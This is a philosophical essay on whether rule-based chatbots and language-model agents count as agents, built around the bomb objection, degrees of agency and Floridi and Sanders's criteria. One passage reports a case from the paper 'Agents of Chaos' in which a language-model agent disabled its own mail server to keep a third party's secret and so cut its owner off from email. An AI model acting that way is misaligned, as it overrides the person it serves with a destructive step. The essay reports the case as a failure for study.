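# Is a pre-programmed chatbot an agent? The bomb objection and the appeal to autonomy

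## What is being asked, and of which machines

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. Adult human beings are the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether infants, spiders, companies and now chatbots, the programs that converse with users in text or speech, are also agents. Some hold that even a simple chatbot that only follows built-in rules is a modest kind of agent. Critics raise the bomb objection, which is that a bomb also changes the world by a built-in rule once something triggers it, yet nobody calls a bomb an agent. The usual reply is that chatbots have more autonomy than bombs and that agency comes in degrees.

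How good that reply is depends on what it takes to act and on which machine is meant. People use the word "chatbot" both for a pizza shop's list of canned answers and for programs that can work on a piece of software for hours.

### Acting and having effects

A fire burns a log to ash, and a cat stalks a bird and may kill it. Both have effects, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry holds that while the fire is active with respect to the log, the cat acts in a sense in which the fire does not. The size of the effect can't explain the difference, since a fire can destroy a town.

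The same contrast exists between movements of one person's body. A woman raises her arm to stop a bus. That night someone tickles her in her sleep, and her arm goes up again. The movement is much the same, but she raised her arm only the first time. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. The most common answer is something in the mind that causes the movement, such as a desire or an intention.

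Two questions are easy to confuse here. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, calls them the problem of action (was this behaviour something the system did?) and the problem of agenthood (can the system do anything?). When a sleeper moves, we know she is an agent and doubt only whether the movement was one of her actions. With a fire, we doubt whether it can act at all. Wong argues that for artificial systems agenthood comes first, since a system that cannot act has no actions to pick out. The two problems are not completely separate, as Wong admits. It is hard to say whether a chatbot can act without some idea of which parts of its behaviour would be the actions.

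We can't tell from grammar whether something is an agent, since we also say that detergent cleans stains and volcanoes destroy villages. According to Wong, sceptics about artificial agency treat "the AI drives the car" as the same manner of speaking. The distinction still matters in practice. Ferrero (2022), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, points out that people have to decide whether they face a doing or a mere happening before they can deal with it, explain it or appraise it. If a colleague deleted a file, for instance, we can ask her why, which we can't do if a power cut erased it.

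### The textbook definition

Computer scientists use the word "agent" far more broadly. Poole and Mackworth, in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening section of their textbook, define an agent as "something that acts in an environment; it does something". Their examples are worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, robots, humans, companies and countries. They also count the wind and rain that erode a landscape as agents, though arguably not computational ones. They judge an agent solely by how it acts, so agents with the same effect are equally good. By that standard, the woman's two arm movements are equally good if each stops a bus.

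The word "agent" has long been used loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, its earliest known use in English is in a treatise on alchemy of 1471, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter. The encyclopedia's *Agency* entry observes that agency in such a broad sense is virtually everywhere, because things constantly change one another. The entry adds that philosophers usually mean something much narrower, the performance of intentional actions.

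None of this makes the textbook definition wrong, since it gives engineers the single vocabulary they want for thermostats and robots. But it explains "agent" by "acts" and leaves "acts" unexplained. Symons and Abumusab (2024), who think that chatbots are agents, object in *Social Agency for Artifacts* that so minimal a criterion blurs the difference between an action and a simple reflex, or between an action and a mere link in a chain of causes. A defender of the chatbot who relies on the textbook definition therefore proves too little, because it also makes agents of the thermostat, the rain and the bomb. The question worth arguing about is whether a chatbot is an agent in a narrower sense that includes a cat but excludes a fire.

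### Degree and kind

Two things differ in degree with respect to a property when both have it and one has more of it, and in kind when only one has it.

The size of a difference does not show whether it is a difference of degree or of kind. AbuMusab's *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents* quotes the philosopher Andrew Lee's remark that mass comes in degrees, but whether a thing has mass does not. A loaded lorry of 40 tonnes has more than 10³⁴ times the mass of an electron, yet they differ in mass only in degree, because both have some. A photon, a particle of light, has none, so it differs from the electron in kind, even though the electron's mass in kilograms is vastly closer to zero than to the lorry's.

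Writers on agency do not always make clear whether they think a simple machine has little agency or none. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, consider a light switch that responds to motion. It can set off one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus, which they call the minimal dimension of agency, and they remark that people do not think of such a switch as having much agency. Taken literally, "not much" implies that the switch has a little. Someone who thinks that a switch merely has effects would say it has none, and measuring how simple the switch is would not settle the disagreement.

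Philosophers divide in roughly the same way. Some hold the degree view, that simple and complex systems differ in how much agency they have. Others hold the threshold view, that a system is not an agent at all unless it has certain capacities, such as the ability to form intentions.

### Agents, moral agents and moral status

A moral agent is an agent that others can rightly hold responsible for its actions. AbuMusab uses infants and nonhuman animals to distinguish agency from moral agency. They uncontroversially perform actions, as when a toddler pulls a dog's tail, but people do not normally hold them responsible.

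A being has moral status when it matters for its own sake, so that others can have duties towards it. The toddler has moral status although she is not yet a moral agent. A hurricane has no moral status and is not a moral agent. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) note in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that people can call it bad when a hurricane kills someone, but that a rational agent who knowingly and willingly kills someone also does wrong. So proving that a chatbot is an agent would not by itself show that anyone could blame it or wrong it.

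Whether a chatbot is an agent matters for two reasons. The first is that agency bears on who is responsible for harm. Symons and Abumusab discuss a Tesla that crashes on autopilot. They argue that to divide blame between the driver and the developers, an investigator has to distinguish the car's decisions from the driver's, and so has to ask what sort of agent the car was, even if nobody means to blame the car. But investigators already separate a worn brake's part in a crash from the driver's without treating the brake as an agent, so the argument proves slightly less than they want. Still, the more a system selects its own means to an end, the less its user controls what happens, and Chai and Railton think this loss of control creates risks peculiar to AI systems that act on their own. The second reason is that some philosophers think a strong enough form of agency would give a machine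 moral status.

Long and colleagues make that case using the term "robust agency". They set aside thermostats and programs that learn to play tic-tac-toe, and describe three levels above them. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject its own beliefs and desires. A rational agent can also ask whether those beliefs and desires are justified, and adopt principles to live by. Long and colleagues argue that if a being has desires, its life plausibly goes better when they are satisfied and worse when they are frustrated. On some theories of welfare, this holds whether or not the being feels anything. Such theories can explain how a person might be harmed after death. They conclude that there is a realistic possibility that robust agency suffices for moral status and that some AI systems will be robust agents by about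 2035. They call this argument more controversial than the one based on consciousness.

The most obvious objection is to the step from desire to welfare. A forum reply, *Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argues that welfare requires outcomes to be better or worse for the being itself, and doubts that they can be for a being that experiences nothing when its goals fail. The comparison with the dead does not remove this doubt, because a dead person once felt things and the imagined machine never has. Later papers have not settled the question. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) lists theories based on agency and on desire among the live hypotheses on which a machine without consciousness could have moral status. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) takes the more common view that moral status requires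 consciousness, and holds that minimal agency does not necessarily confer that status.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) make the boldest recent claim, that a machine could be a person without sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They borrow John Rawls's political conception of a person as someone with two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for forming and pursuing a conception of the good, and argue that neither requires sentience. A machine with both would be a person, with claims of its own on others. They do not think any present system has these capacities or that future models will acquire them by accident.

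All of these arguments concern machines with something like beliefs, desires or principles. Moral status is hardly at issue for a chatbot that prints canned answers, and whether we call it an "agent" matters mostly for questions of responsibility.

### Where the rules sit

Every chatbot has a policy, a rule that maps its inputs to outputs. Chatbots differ in where that rule is and how it got there.

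In the simplest chatbots, a programmer wrote the rules that determine each reply. A menu chatbot offers a fixed set of choices and returns a stored answer to each. An if-then chatbot is slightly more flexible. For example, it might print a paragraph on refunds if the message contains the word "refund", and an apology if the message matches no rule. AbuMusab, who argues that more advanced chatbots are social agents, calls both kinds at most a verbal menu, since they fail at any question that nobody planned for. Their rules are lines of code, so anyone who can read the code can look up in advance what the chatbot will print.

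Nobody wrote a language model's policy in that way. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. In training, a general-purpose learning algorithm runs over an enormous quantity of text and changes those numbers until the network predicts well how a text continues. Chai and Railton stress the contrast with pre-programmed rules, and they are right about how the models are made. But after training, the numbers ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. If "pre-programmed" means that the responses to inputs are settled before the system runs, then a trained model is pre-programmed too, except that training settles only the odds of each possible next word, and the software usually draws one by chance. This is why ChatGPT can give a different answer each time to the same question, as Poole and Mackworth observe.

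Developers also steer these models with rules in plain language. An early example is Sparrow, a research chatbot that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2022. It had 23 rules for ethical conversation, and DeepMind designed it, among other things, not to deceive users about what it was. DeepMind had people talk to Sparrow and judge whether its answers broke a rule, then trained the model on those judgements. This adjusted the same numbers as the rest of its training. Symons and Abumusab call the rules "built-in", which could wrongly suggest 23 lines of if-then code.

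The written principles have since grown much longer. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, OpenAI has published a Model Spec for its own, and both companies use these documents in training. A business that deploys a model usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before the user's first message. These instructions are rules, but they reach the model as input and do not change its trained numbers. Whether the model follows them depends on what it learned in training.

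Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe language-model agents as language models inside a scaffolding, or harness, that supplies memory, planning and tools. The most widely used in mid-2026 were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The model produces a request, such as to run a test on some code. The harness carries it out, adds the result to the model's input text, and runs the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in one task. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on what the model has learned, the ordinary code in the harness, and the text that accumulates during the task, some of which the model wrote.

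The abilities of such systems have changed quickly. In tests in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser and wrote working attacks on them, in almost every case after only an initial request to look for a flaw. Stronger models have followed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call systems of this sort autonomous, by which they mean only that the systems choose among actions, adjust their plans and continue without constant human guidance. Some other meanings of the word require much more. As Chai and Railton point out, the goals still come mostly from outside the system. A passenger names the destination or an engineer sets the coding task, and the system works out the steps.

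The industry's use of the word "agents" for these products doesn't settle whether they are agents. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) proposes that a system should be called an agent only if it makes lasting, measurable changes to its environment, pursues goals through plans of several steps, and keeps track of state between interactions. Basic chatbots fail that test, and so would a thermostat, which Poole and Mackworth count as an agent. But Bent offers the test as a way to classify software, and deliberately avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical weight. A coding system could meet all three criteria, and it would still be an open question whether it acts, as the cat does, or only has effects, as the fire does.

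## The bomb objection, premise by premise

A shop's if-then chatbot prints a paragraph on refunds when a customer types "refunds", and the customer may then return a pair of shoes. A contact bomb explodes when something touches it. The bomb objection depends on how similar these two events are.

Critics of machine agency have made similar points before. One reader, in Philosophy Now's *Letters*, argues that the relevant agent is the programmer, and compares a completely pre-programmed robot with a passenger on a runaway train, who is present at the accident but has no control over it. The comparison is slightly off, because the passenger is an agent who can't affect the train, whereas a bomb, according to the objection, can't do anything at all. *Machine Intentions*, a paper on whether robots can act, considers the broader sceptical question of why we should think an artefact could ever act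 of its own accord when its design completely determines its purpose and function. If that is a good reason for doubt, it applies to every artefact, however complicated. The bomb objection is easier to answer, at least in principle, because it rests on a comparison. One way to answer it is to find a difference between the chatbot and the bomb and show that the difference matters to agency.

### Two forms of the argument

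There are two ways to turn the comparison into an argument, and they prove different things. In the parity form, the critic argues that the chatbot and the bomb stand or fall together:

1. What supposedly makes the chatbot an agent is that it changes the world, by a built-in rule, when something triggers it.
2. A bomb also changes the world, by a built-in rule, when something triggers it.
3. Nothing else about either of them bears on whether it is an agent.
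4. So either both are agents or neither is.
5. A bomb is not an agent.
6. So the chatbot is not an agent.

In the overreach form, the critic attacks a criterion of agency and leaves the chatbot alone:

1. According to the proposed criterion, anything that changes the world by a built-in rule when something triggers it is an agent.
2. A bomb meets that criterion.
3. A bomb is not an agent.
4. So the criterion is wrong.

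The overreach form needs fewer premises but proves less, because the chatbot could still be an agent by some better criterion. To rule that out, the critic would have to show that the bomb also meets every criterion the chatbot meets, and no single example can show that.

Philosophers of technology often argue in this second way, by showing that a criterion includes something that plainly doesn't belong. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders counted a program as autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to an interaction. Véliz (2021) replied in *Moral zombies* that tornadoes can also operate without human help. Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, argue the same way against the idea that technologies have special moral relevance because they change which actions are open to people. A faster yacht changes the options of someone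 who wants to sail from Syracuse to Athens, but so does a storm or a new volcanic island.

Defenders of chatbot agency can also argue from parity. Abumusab (2023), in *Can Large Language Models as Chatbots be Social Agents?*, adopts an account on which even bacteria are agents, and concludes that if they are, a chatbot certainly is. This reverses the bomb argument by comparing the chatbot to a supposed agent instead of a supposed non-agent. Its starting point is weaker, because many more philosophers would deny that a bacterium acts than would insist that a bomb does. But both arguments need the premise that the chatbot is like the other thing in the respects that matter, and this is the hardest premise to defend in each.

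### Which premise each reply denies

Both forms are valid, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to reject a premise.

The simplest reply is that a bomb is an agent, as Poole and Mackworth's textbook definition implies. This reply defeats both forms of the objection, but it requires giving up the distinction between the cat and the fire.

Someone who appeals to autonomy denies premise 3 of the parity form, the claim that nothing else about the two machines bears on agency. They reply that the chatbot operates independently in some way or to some extent that the bomb does not. They have no premise to deny in the overreach form, so they can only agree that the old criterion was wrong and offer a new one. The new criterion must include the chatbot and exclude the bomb, and "more autonomous" does neither until someone explains what autonomy is and how much of it is enough.

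The other half of the usual reply, that agency comes in degrees, does not deny any premise as it stands. If the bomb has a little agency, then it is an agent, and the defender has given the textbook's answer in milder terms. If it has none, the defender still has to explain what the chatbot has that the bomb lacks entirely.

A defender of language models can object that the phrase "built-in rule" in premise 1 does not fit them, because nobody wrote a language model's policy line by line, as somebody wrote the refund rule. This objection does not apply to the shop's chatbot, whose rules are as built-in as the bomb's.

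Another way to deny premise 3 is to point to what the chatbot produces. AbuMusab thinks that any agent that can hold a conversation is a social agent, and no bomb can hold one. AbuMusab requires coherent, relevant replies to unforeseen remarks, kept up for a reasonable time and with a success rate of perhaps 70% or higher. This argument looks promising for ChatGPT, but a chatbot that looks for the word "refund" would fall far short of the standard. AbuMusab also assumes that AI systems are agents and asks only whether they are social ones, so the argument gives critics who doubt that assumption no reason to accept it.

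Finally, some people accept the argument. If agency requires intentions, a bomb and a simple chatbot both lack it, whether or not they resemble each other. Some engineers reach a similar conclusion on different grounds. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sorts AI systems by how they are organised, and places both a chatbot without memory and an automation rule that runs on a schedule below the minimum for being an agent. A scheduled rule starts the way a time bomb does, so this taxonomy groups a chatbot without memory with a machine triggered by a clock. Other chatbots may not fall below the minimum, because the paper also says that memory and tools can change a system's place, depending on their role in its behaviour.

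The critic must also say who acts when the chatbot prints its reply. The usual answer is the programmer. Misselhorn, who counts a chess program as an artificial agent but not a moral one, considers the objection that the programmers make the program's decisions. The program takes in the position, works out which moves are permissible and calculates which is most promising. Misselhorn replies that the objection loses force as artificial intelligence advances. Chess is already an example, since the people who wrote a strong chess program usually can't predict its next move, and most of them would lose to it. The maker of a contact bomb, by comparison, knows exactly what it will do when something touches it. But the programmers' inability to predict a move doesn't settle whether the move is the program's own, since people often can't predict the weather either, and the weather isn't an agent.

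### Eight test devices

In these premises, "the chatbot" and "a bomb" could each mean any of several machines, so either side can easily win the argument by choosing a pair that suits it. Applying every proposed criterion for agency to the same eight test devices makes this harder.

| Device | What sets it off | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Contact bomb | Something touches it | It explodes |
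| Time bomb | A clock reaches a set time | It explodes |
| Selective sea mine | A ship of a certain kind comes near | It explodes, though other ships pass safely |
| Homing weapon | Someone launches it at a moving target | It changes course whenever the target does |
| Thermostat | The room falls below a set temperature | It turns the heating on, then off once the room is warm |
| If-then chatbot | A message arrives | It prints the stored reply that matches the message |
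| Language-model chatbot with written rules | A message arrives | It composes a reply, under the influence of its training and the rules |
| Language-model agent | Someone gives it a task | It takes many steps with software tools, and the result of each affects the next |

The order is not a ranking. A ranking would put all the weapons below the if-then chatbot, but on several measures they have more of whatever makes something an agent. The mine has to tell one sort of ship from another, which is surely harder than finding six letters in a message. The homing weapon keeps adjusting to a moving target, while the if-then chatbot prints its paragraph and stops. Even the contact bomb does better on Bent's requirement of lasting changes to the environment, which basic chatbots fail because they are simple mappings from input to output. A bomb is a simple mapping too, but its effects last.

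The time bomb is a problem for common industry definitions of an AI agent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects such descriptions and finds that most imply a system that can take at least one step in running a program without user input. They often leave it unclear whether a simple prompt-and-response system would qualify. A program running the time bomb's clock takes thousands of steps without input from anyone. These descriptions were not meant to answer a philosophical question, but a definition that rests on this condition alone counts the time bomb as an agent and may exclude the ordinary chatbot.

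The parity form is strongest against the if-then chatbot. Almost any feature that might seem to make that program an agent also belongs to one of the weapons, often to a greater degree. The exception is that the chatbot outputs language, but a stored sentence is a weak basis for agency. The critic can't rely on the contact bomb against the language-model agent, because that agent can read an error message, change its plan and try again, which no contact bomb can do. The critic would have to compare the agent with the homing weapon instead, and argue that the remaining differences don't matter.

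### Taking away the explosion

Both forms of the argument include the premise that a bomb is not an agent. The only support for it so far is an intuition, though a good one as intuitions go, since everyone would share it. But a bomb does harm, works only once, and destroys itself in the process, and any of these features might make us reluctant to call it an agent for reasons unrelated to agency. For instance, it is hard to think of something as acting when everything it ever does is over in an instant.

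Like the bomb, a fire sprinkler has a trigger and a built-in rule, opening when the air around it gets hot enough, but it saves lives. An ordinary sprinkler head works only once, because the heat breaks a glass bulb that holds back the water, so suppose that a caretaker resets this one after every fire. The sprinkler now does good and survives to work again, but it still seems wrong to call it an agent. If it puts out a fire in an empty warehouse, the owner may well be grateful to the person who insisted on fitting it rather than to the sprinkler. The intuition about the bomb therefore does not seem to depend on the harm or the self-destruction.

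AbuMusab discusses a device even closer to a chatbot, a teddy bear that says "hi" when a child squeezes its paw. He allows that this is an extremely minimal social interaction, whose level would be just above zero if anyone could measure it. He argues that it is not a conversation, because the bear can't get past the greeting or cope with anything unforeseen, and so the bear does not qualify as a social agent on that basis. He doesn't say whether it is some simpler kind of agent. An if-then chatbot is roughly a bear with many paws, each of which produces a different phrase. If the bear with one working paw isn't an agent, it is hard to see why adding more paws would make it one, so a critic of the simplest chatbots could use the bear as the example instead of a bomb.

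Suppose the sprinkler has no caretaker and instead closes by itself when the room has cooled, then opens again if the fire returns. It now works like a thermostat, with water in place of heating. Its output changes the condition it responds to, which was not true of the bomb, the bear or the earlier sprinkler. We may be less sure that this sprinkler isn't an agent. It isn't silly to say that a thermostat is keeping the room at 20 degrees, whereas the contact bomb isn't maintaining or working towards anything while it sits there.

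This weakens the objection a little. The critic uses the bomb, the most convenient example, to stand for every machine with a built-in rule, but someone can be certain about the bomb and undecided about the thermostat. If the objection is meant to cover all pre-programmed machines, the critic should be willing to make it with the self-closing sprinkler, which would persuade fewer people.

### Agency or blame?

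The intuition is also suspect because people who refuse to call a bomb an agent may only mean that blaming the bomb would be absurd.

Peterson and Spahn begin with a case of this kind, the suicide attack in the Moscow metro that killed 39 people on 29 March 2010. They write that most laypeople would presumably concede that the bomb was not a moral agent that anyone could hold responsible. By common sense, the bomber was at least partly responsible, and perhaps so were the people who helped her. A few people might add Alfred Nobel, who invented an explosive used in many bombs. Peterson and Spahn offer no survey of lay opinion, but their claim is plausible without one.

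Peterson and Spahn are arguing against the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who holds that moral agency is spread over human beings and technological artefacts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Verbeek regards artefacts as "active mediators" of what people perceive and do. A search engine, for example, influences what its users see by how it orders the results. Peterson and Spahn accept that artefacts have this influence but deny that it amounts to agency. A path through an Alpine valley also promotes a certain kind of use, but it would be a mistake to call the path an agent that performs intentional actions. Much of the case for chatbots as social agents rests on their influence on friendships, trade and politics, so the path example is a reason for caution there too.

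But the Moscow example by itself concerns responsibility. A toddler who pulls a dog's tail isn't a moral agent either, but she still acts. Symons and Abumusab can accept everything Peterson and Spahn say about the bomb's lack of responsibility and still hold that chatbots are agents, since they never claimed that anyone should blame a chatbot. If the bomb objection rested entirely on blame, it would be an objection to a view its main targets don't hold.

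Whether something acts and whether we should resent it are different questions, as an android imagined by the philosopher Susan Wolf shows. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* describes it as a human being to all appearances, although its actions, choices and even cognitive processes are entirely programmed. Wolf's wider concern is whether it is rational to resent or appreciate someone after we learn that their conduct was determined. The same paper points out that a car that won't start may anger us, but the thought of punishing it is absurd. Even if we concluded that nobody should ever resent the android, we might still say that it walked to the shop and bought some milk. That may be a mistake, but giving up resentment doesn't require us to stop saying it.

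Blame doesn't explain the whole intuition, because we still distinguish acting from merely having effects even when blame isn't involved. Suppose a cat gets into a shop at night, jumps onto the counter and sets off the burglar alarm. Neither the cat nor the alarm is responsible for anything, yet the cat jumped and the alarm only went off. If we were reluctant to call the alarm an agent only because we were reluctant to blame it, we would be just as reluctant about the cat, and we aren't. The diagnosis explains some of the drama in the Moscow example, but it doesn't answer the objection.

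Peterson and Spahn explain the contrast by arguing that technologies are passive and that the active party is the designer or inventor who decides to produce or sell them. On their view, an artefact affects people, but not independently of that person. If this is right, the critic can offer a reason as well as an intuition, and that reason applies to all eight test devices.

It is not clear what kind of independence Peterson and Spahn require. A child's effects on the world also depend on a decision by her parents, and nobody infers that children are passive. So a thing can't be passive just because it would not have existed without someone's decision. Perhaps they mean that an artefact is passive if its designer settles what it will do. That is true of the contact bomb but much less true of a language model, whose makers often can't tell what it will answer, and the examples they use to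 introduce their thesis are bridges, word processors and bombs. They acknowledge that the effects of a technology can be very difficult or impossible to foresee, but they don't think this makes it active. This suggests that they would also deny that a language model is active, but they would need a further argument.

### The machine's own part

Symons and Abumusab connect agency with blame differently. They think we need a notion of machine agency that allows for kinds and degrees in order to divide the blame for the Tesla crash among the people involved.

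Symons and Abumusab argue that a car on autopilot has a high level of agency on a motorway, where there is little to take into account, and a lower level in a crowded city centre. It has little agency, or perhaps none, in its dealings with other road users. When an ambulance has to get through a narrow street in Lisbon, pedestrians may expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement, but the same manoeuvre might alarm pedestrians in San Francisco. A driver familiar with the city knows this, but the autopilot probably doesn't account for it. How much we blame the driver for leaving the autopilot on, or the developers for letting it run there, depends on what the autopilot could handle.

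Their other case is the anti-lock braking system, which stops a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. Sensors measure wheel speed, and when a control module determines that a wheel is about to lock, it signals a hydraulic modulator to rapidly release and reapply that wheel's brake. This happens too fast for the driver to be conscious of it. Symons and Abumusab infer that the driver is not morally responsible for what the control module decides, although the system can also count as an extension of the driver's own agency.

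The braking system is closer to a bomb than the autopilot is, because it has a sensor, a fixed rule and a response. If it has some agency because no human is in control during that fraction of a second, then so does the sea mine, because no human is in control when the ship comes near. Symons and Abumusab might accept that, but they would then join those who answer the objection by admitting weapons as agents. The argument about responsibility doesn't require them to accept it. As with the worn brake, an investigator who asks why a mine sank a hospital ship can find out what the mine could distinguish without deciding whether it acted.

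Peterson and Spahn show how to describe such a contribution without agency. They imagine a terrorist who presses a red button on a suitcase in a big city. Ten million people die if the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, and nothing happens if it is empty. The terrorist does the same thing with the same intention in both cases, but on any theory that gives some weight to consequences, the bomb changes how we should judge the act. Their Weak Neutrality Thesis holds that artefacts are never moral agents and never responsible, though they sometimes affect the moral evaluation of what people do. Brey (2014) proposes the term "moral factor" for this role, which covers any component of a network that has moral implications. We can use these terms to say everything we need to about a brake or a mine, and probably about an if-then chatbot, without calling it an agent.

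It is less obviously sufficient for the newest systems. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a language-model agent that had to obey its owner while keeping a secret for someone else. The agent disabled its own mail server, which also cut its owner off from the email, when it could have asked the other person to change a password. The paper compares this failure to those of early rule-based programs, which had no grasp of what their actions would change or leave unchanged. It leaves open the question of who is responsible when the values an agent gets from its provider conflict with those it gets from its owner.

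To explain what went wrong there, we have to mention an option the system had but did not take. Explaining what a contact bomb does involves no such option. This difference is a reason to doubt premise 3 of the parity form when the machine is a language-model agent. A critic can reply that a chess program also leaves thousands of moves unplayed, and that selecting one output from many is not the same as deciding on it. The critic may be right, but the argument is then about what it takes to decide rather than about bombs.

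## The view that agency comes in degrees

People who hold the degree view think that something can have more or less agency, with no sharp point at which agency begins. A ten-year-old decides far more than a newborn, for example, but no parent could name the day the child started deciding. People who hold this view wouldn't expect a yes or no answer to whether a chess program decides on its moves. They would ask which of the abilities that make up adult human agency the program has, and how much of each.

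Symons and Abumusab argue for this view mainly by attacking thresholds for agency. These thresholds go back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who tied action to intention. Kenneth Himma, for instance, holds that an agent must be able to have mental states, such as beliefs and intentions, that directly cause what it does, and he thinks this presupposes consciousness. Brey's threshold is higher, since he makes action depend on rational thought and self-interested judgement.

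They complain that such thresholds exclude beings that plainly act. A young child or a chimpanzee may grab a toy from someone to play with it, with little grasp of what will follow. This is a good objection to Brey, because the child acts without much rational thought, but not to Himma, because the child wants the toy and is presumably conscious. The example shows that some philosophers have set the threshold too high, but not that there should be no threshold.

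Their argument about dividing blame for accidents doesn't establish degrees of agency either, because we can call a machine that contributes to a crash what Brey calls a "moral factor" without calling it an agent.

The best argument for the degree view comes from biology. Symons and Abumusab model their approach on work by Paco Calvo and colleagues on plants and very simple animals such as nematode worms. A plant has nothing like an adult human's beliefs and desires, but it has some of the capacities that contribute to human cognition, and researchers can study these one at a time. If the parts of cognition occur separately in nature, the parts of agency may too, and there is little reason to expect a machine to have all of them or none. The argument doesn't establish what those parts are or whether a contact bomb has any of them.

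### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

The best-known list of criteria for agency in machines comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They wanted a notion of agency that didn't depend on free will or mental states. They begin by describing a person, Jan, only as something that produces effects in its environment. They note that this description also fits an earthquake, so they add three criteria. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes.

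Whether something meets these criteria depends on what they call a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer has chosen to record. A mechanic records the condition of a car's engine and a collector records who has owned it, and neither description is wrong.

Floridi and Sanders sort objects by what about thirty seconds of video would show. A rock is not interactive, autonomous or adaptable. A pendulum is only autonomous, since it swings without prompting, and a postbox is only interactive. A juggernaut, a huge vehicle that crushes whatever is in its path, is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable. A human being meets all three criteria. Only something that meets all three is an agent, so this account is less gradual than it may seem. A system can be more or less adaptable, but one that isn't adaptable at all isn't an agent.

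Their most instructive example is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that the computer scientist Donald Michie designed to play noughts and crosses. It has a matchbox for each of some 300 positions, containing coloured beads that stand for the legal moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move Menace played, and after a draw or a win, adds more beads for those moves. After enough games Menace never loses.

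Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent with moves that the position doesn't fully determine. At this level it is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level it is also adaptable, and therefore an agent. Someone who looks inside the boxes sees that Menace always follows the same rule, which is to draw a bead and adjust the beads afterwards, and that the beads are part of the machine's state. At this level Menace is not adaptable, and therefore not an agent.

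Floridi and Sanders accept this result, but they deny that the choice of level is arbitrary, because some levels suit a given purpose better than others. They think a level that hides the code is appropriate for commercial software whose users can't read the code. But the result is awkward for the dispute about bombs. A critic who says that a chatbot merely follows built-in rules describes it at a level where the rules are visible. A defender can choose a level that hides them, but then the chatbot would stop being an agent if the company published its code. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, distinguishes the user's view of a system from the designer's. It argues that a system controlled by an unmodifiable table of rules is not a moral agent on the designer's view, and that the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. An if-then chatbot is little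 more than such a table, though the argument is about moral agency rather than agency in general.

The table below applies the criteria to the eight test devices. The observer records everything that enters and leaves a device from when it is switched on or armed until it stops working, but can't see inside it.

| Device | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact bomb | Yes: it explodes when something touches it | No: it does nothing until then | No: the same touch would always set it off |
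| Time bomb | No: nothing outside affects it once it is set | Yes: it explodes without a stimulus | No: its timing rule is fixed |
| Selective sea mine | Yes: it responds to certain ships | No: it waits for one | No: it always selects in the same way |
| Homing weapon | Yes: it turns when its target turns | Yes: it flies on even if nothing changes | No: its steering rule is fixed |
| Thermostat | Yes: it responds to the temperature | No: it switches only when the temperature changes | No: it always switches at the set point |
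| If-then chatbot | Yes: it answers messages | No: it is idle between them | No: the same word always brings the same reply |
| Language-model chatbot with written rules | Yes: it answers messages | Yes, by the standard used for Menace: the message doesn't fully determine the reply | Partly: a correction changes later replies in the same conversation |
| Language-model agent | Yes: it responds to requests and to the results of its steps | Yes: it goes on working without a new request | Partly: it changes its method when one fails |

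The if-then chatbot has the same entries as the contact bomb, the mine and the thermostat for all three criteria, so the critic is right that, on these criteria, the simplest chatbot is no more an agent than a bomb. The autonomy entries are worse for the defender, because the time bomb has autonomy and the if-then chatbot does not. Someone who says that chatbots in general have more autonomy than bombs must therefore mean autonomy in a different sense.

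The language-model systems do better, and no weapon in the table meets all three criteria. Together, the criteria include some chatbots and exclude the bombs, as the overreach form of the objection requires. But they do so only at the chosen level. An observer who can see that the model's trained numbers stay fixed will regard the text of the conversation as equivalent to Menace's beads and conclude that the model's rule never changed.

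### Earthquakes, paint and an octopus

Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that Floridi and Sanders's notion of an agent is too broad. If Jan and an earthquake are both agents, the word adds nothing to "cause" or "force", and only adjectives such as "rational" or "moral" can distinguish agents. This would be a strong objection to the description of Jan that Floridi and Sanders start with. But they mention the earthquake to show that this description leaves out too much, and they add the three criteria to fix this.

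The complaint has some force when applied to the things the criteria count as agents. One of Floridi and Sanders's examples is SmartPaint, a paint whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure underneath, so that engineers can find the places that need repair. They conclude that the paint is an agent at one level of abstraction. The criteria exclude bombs, but because they include this paint, they give doubtful support to the claim that chatbots act.

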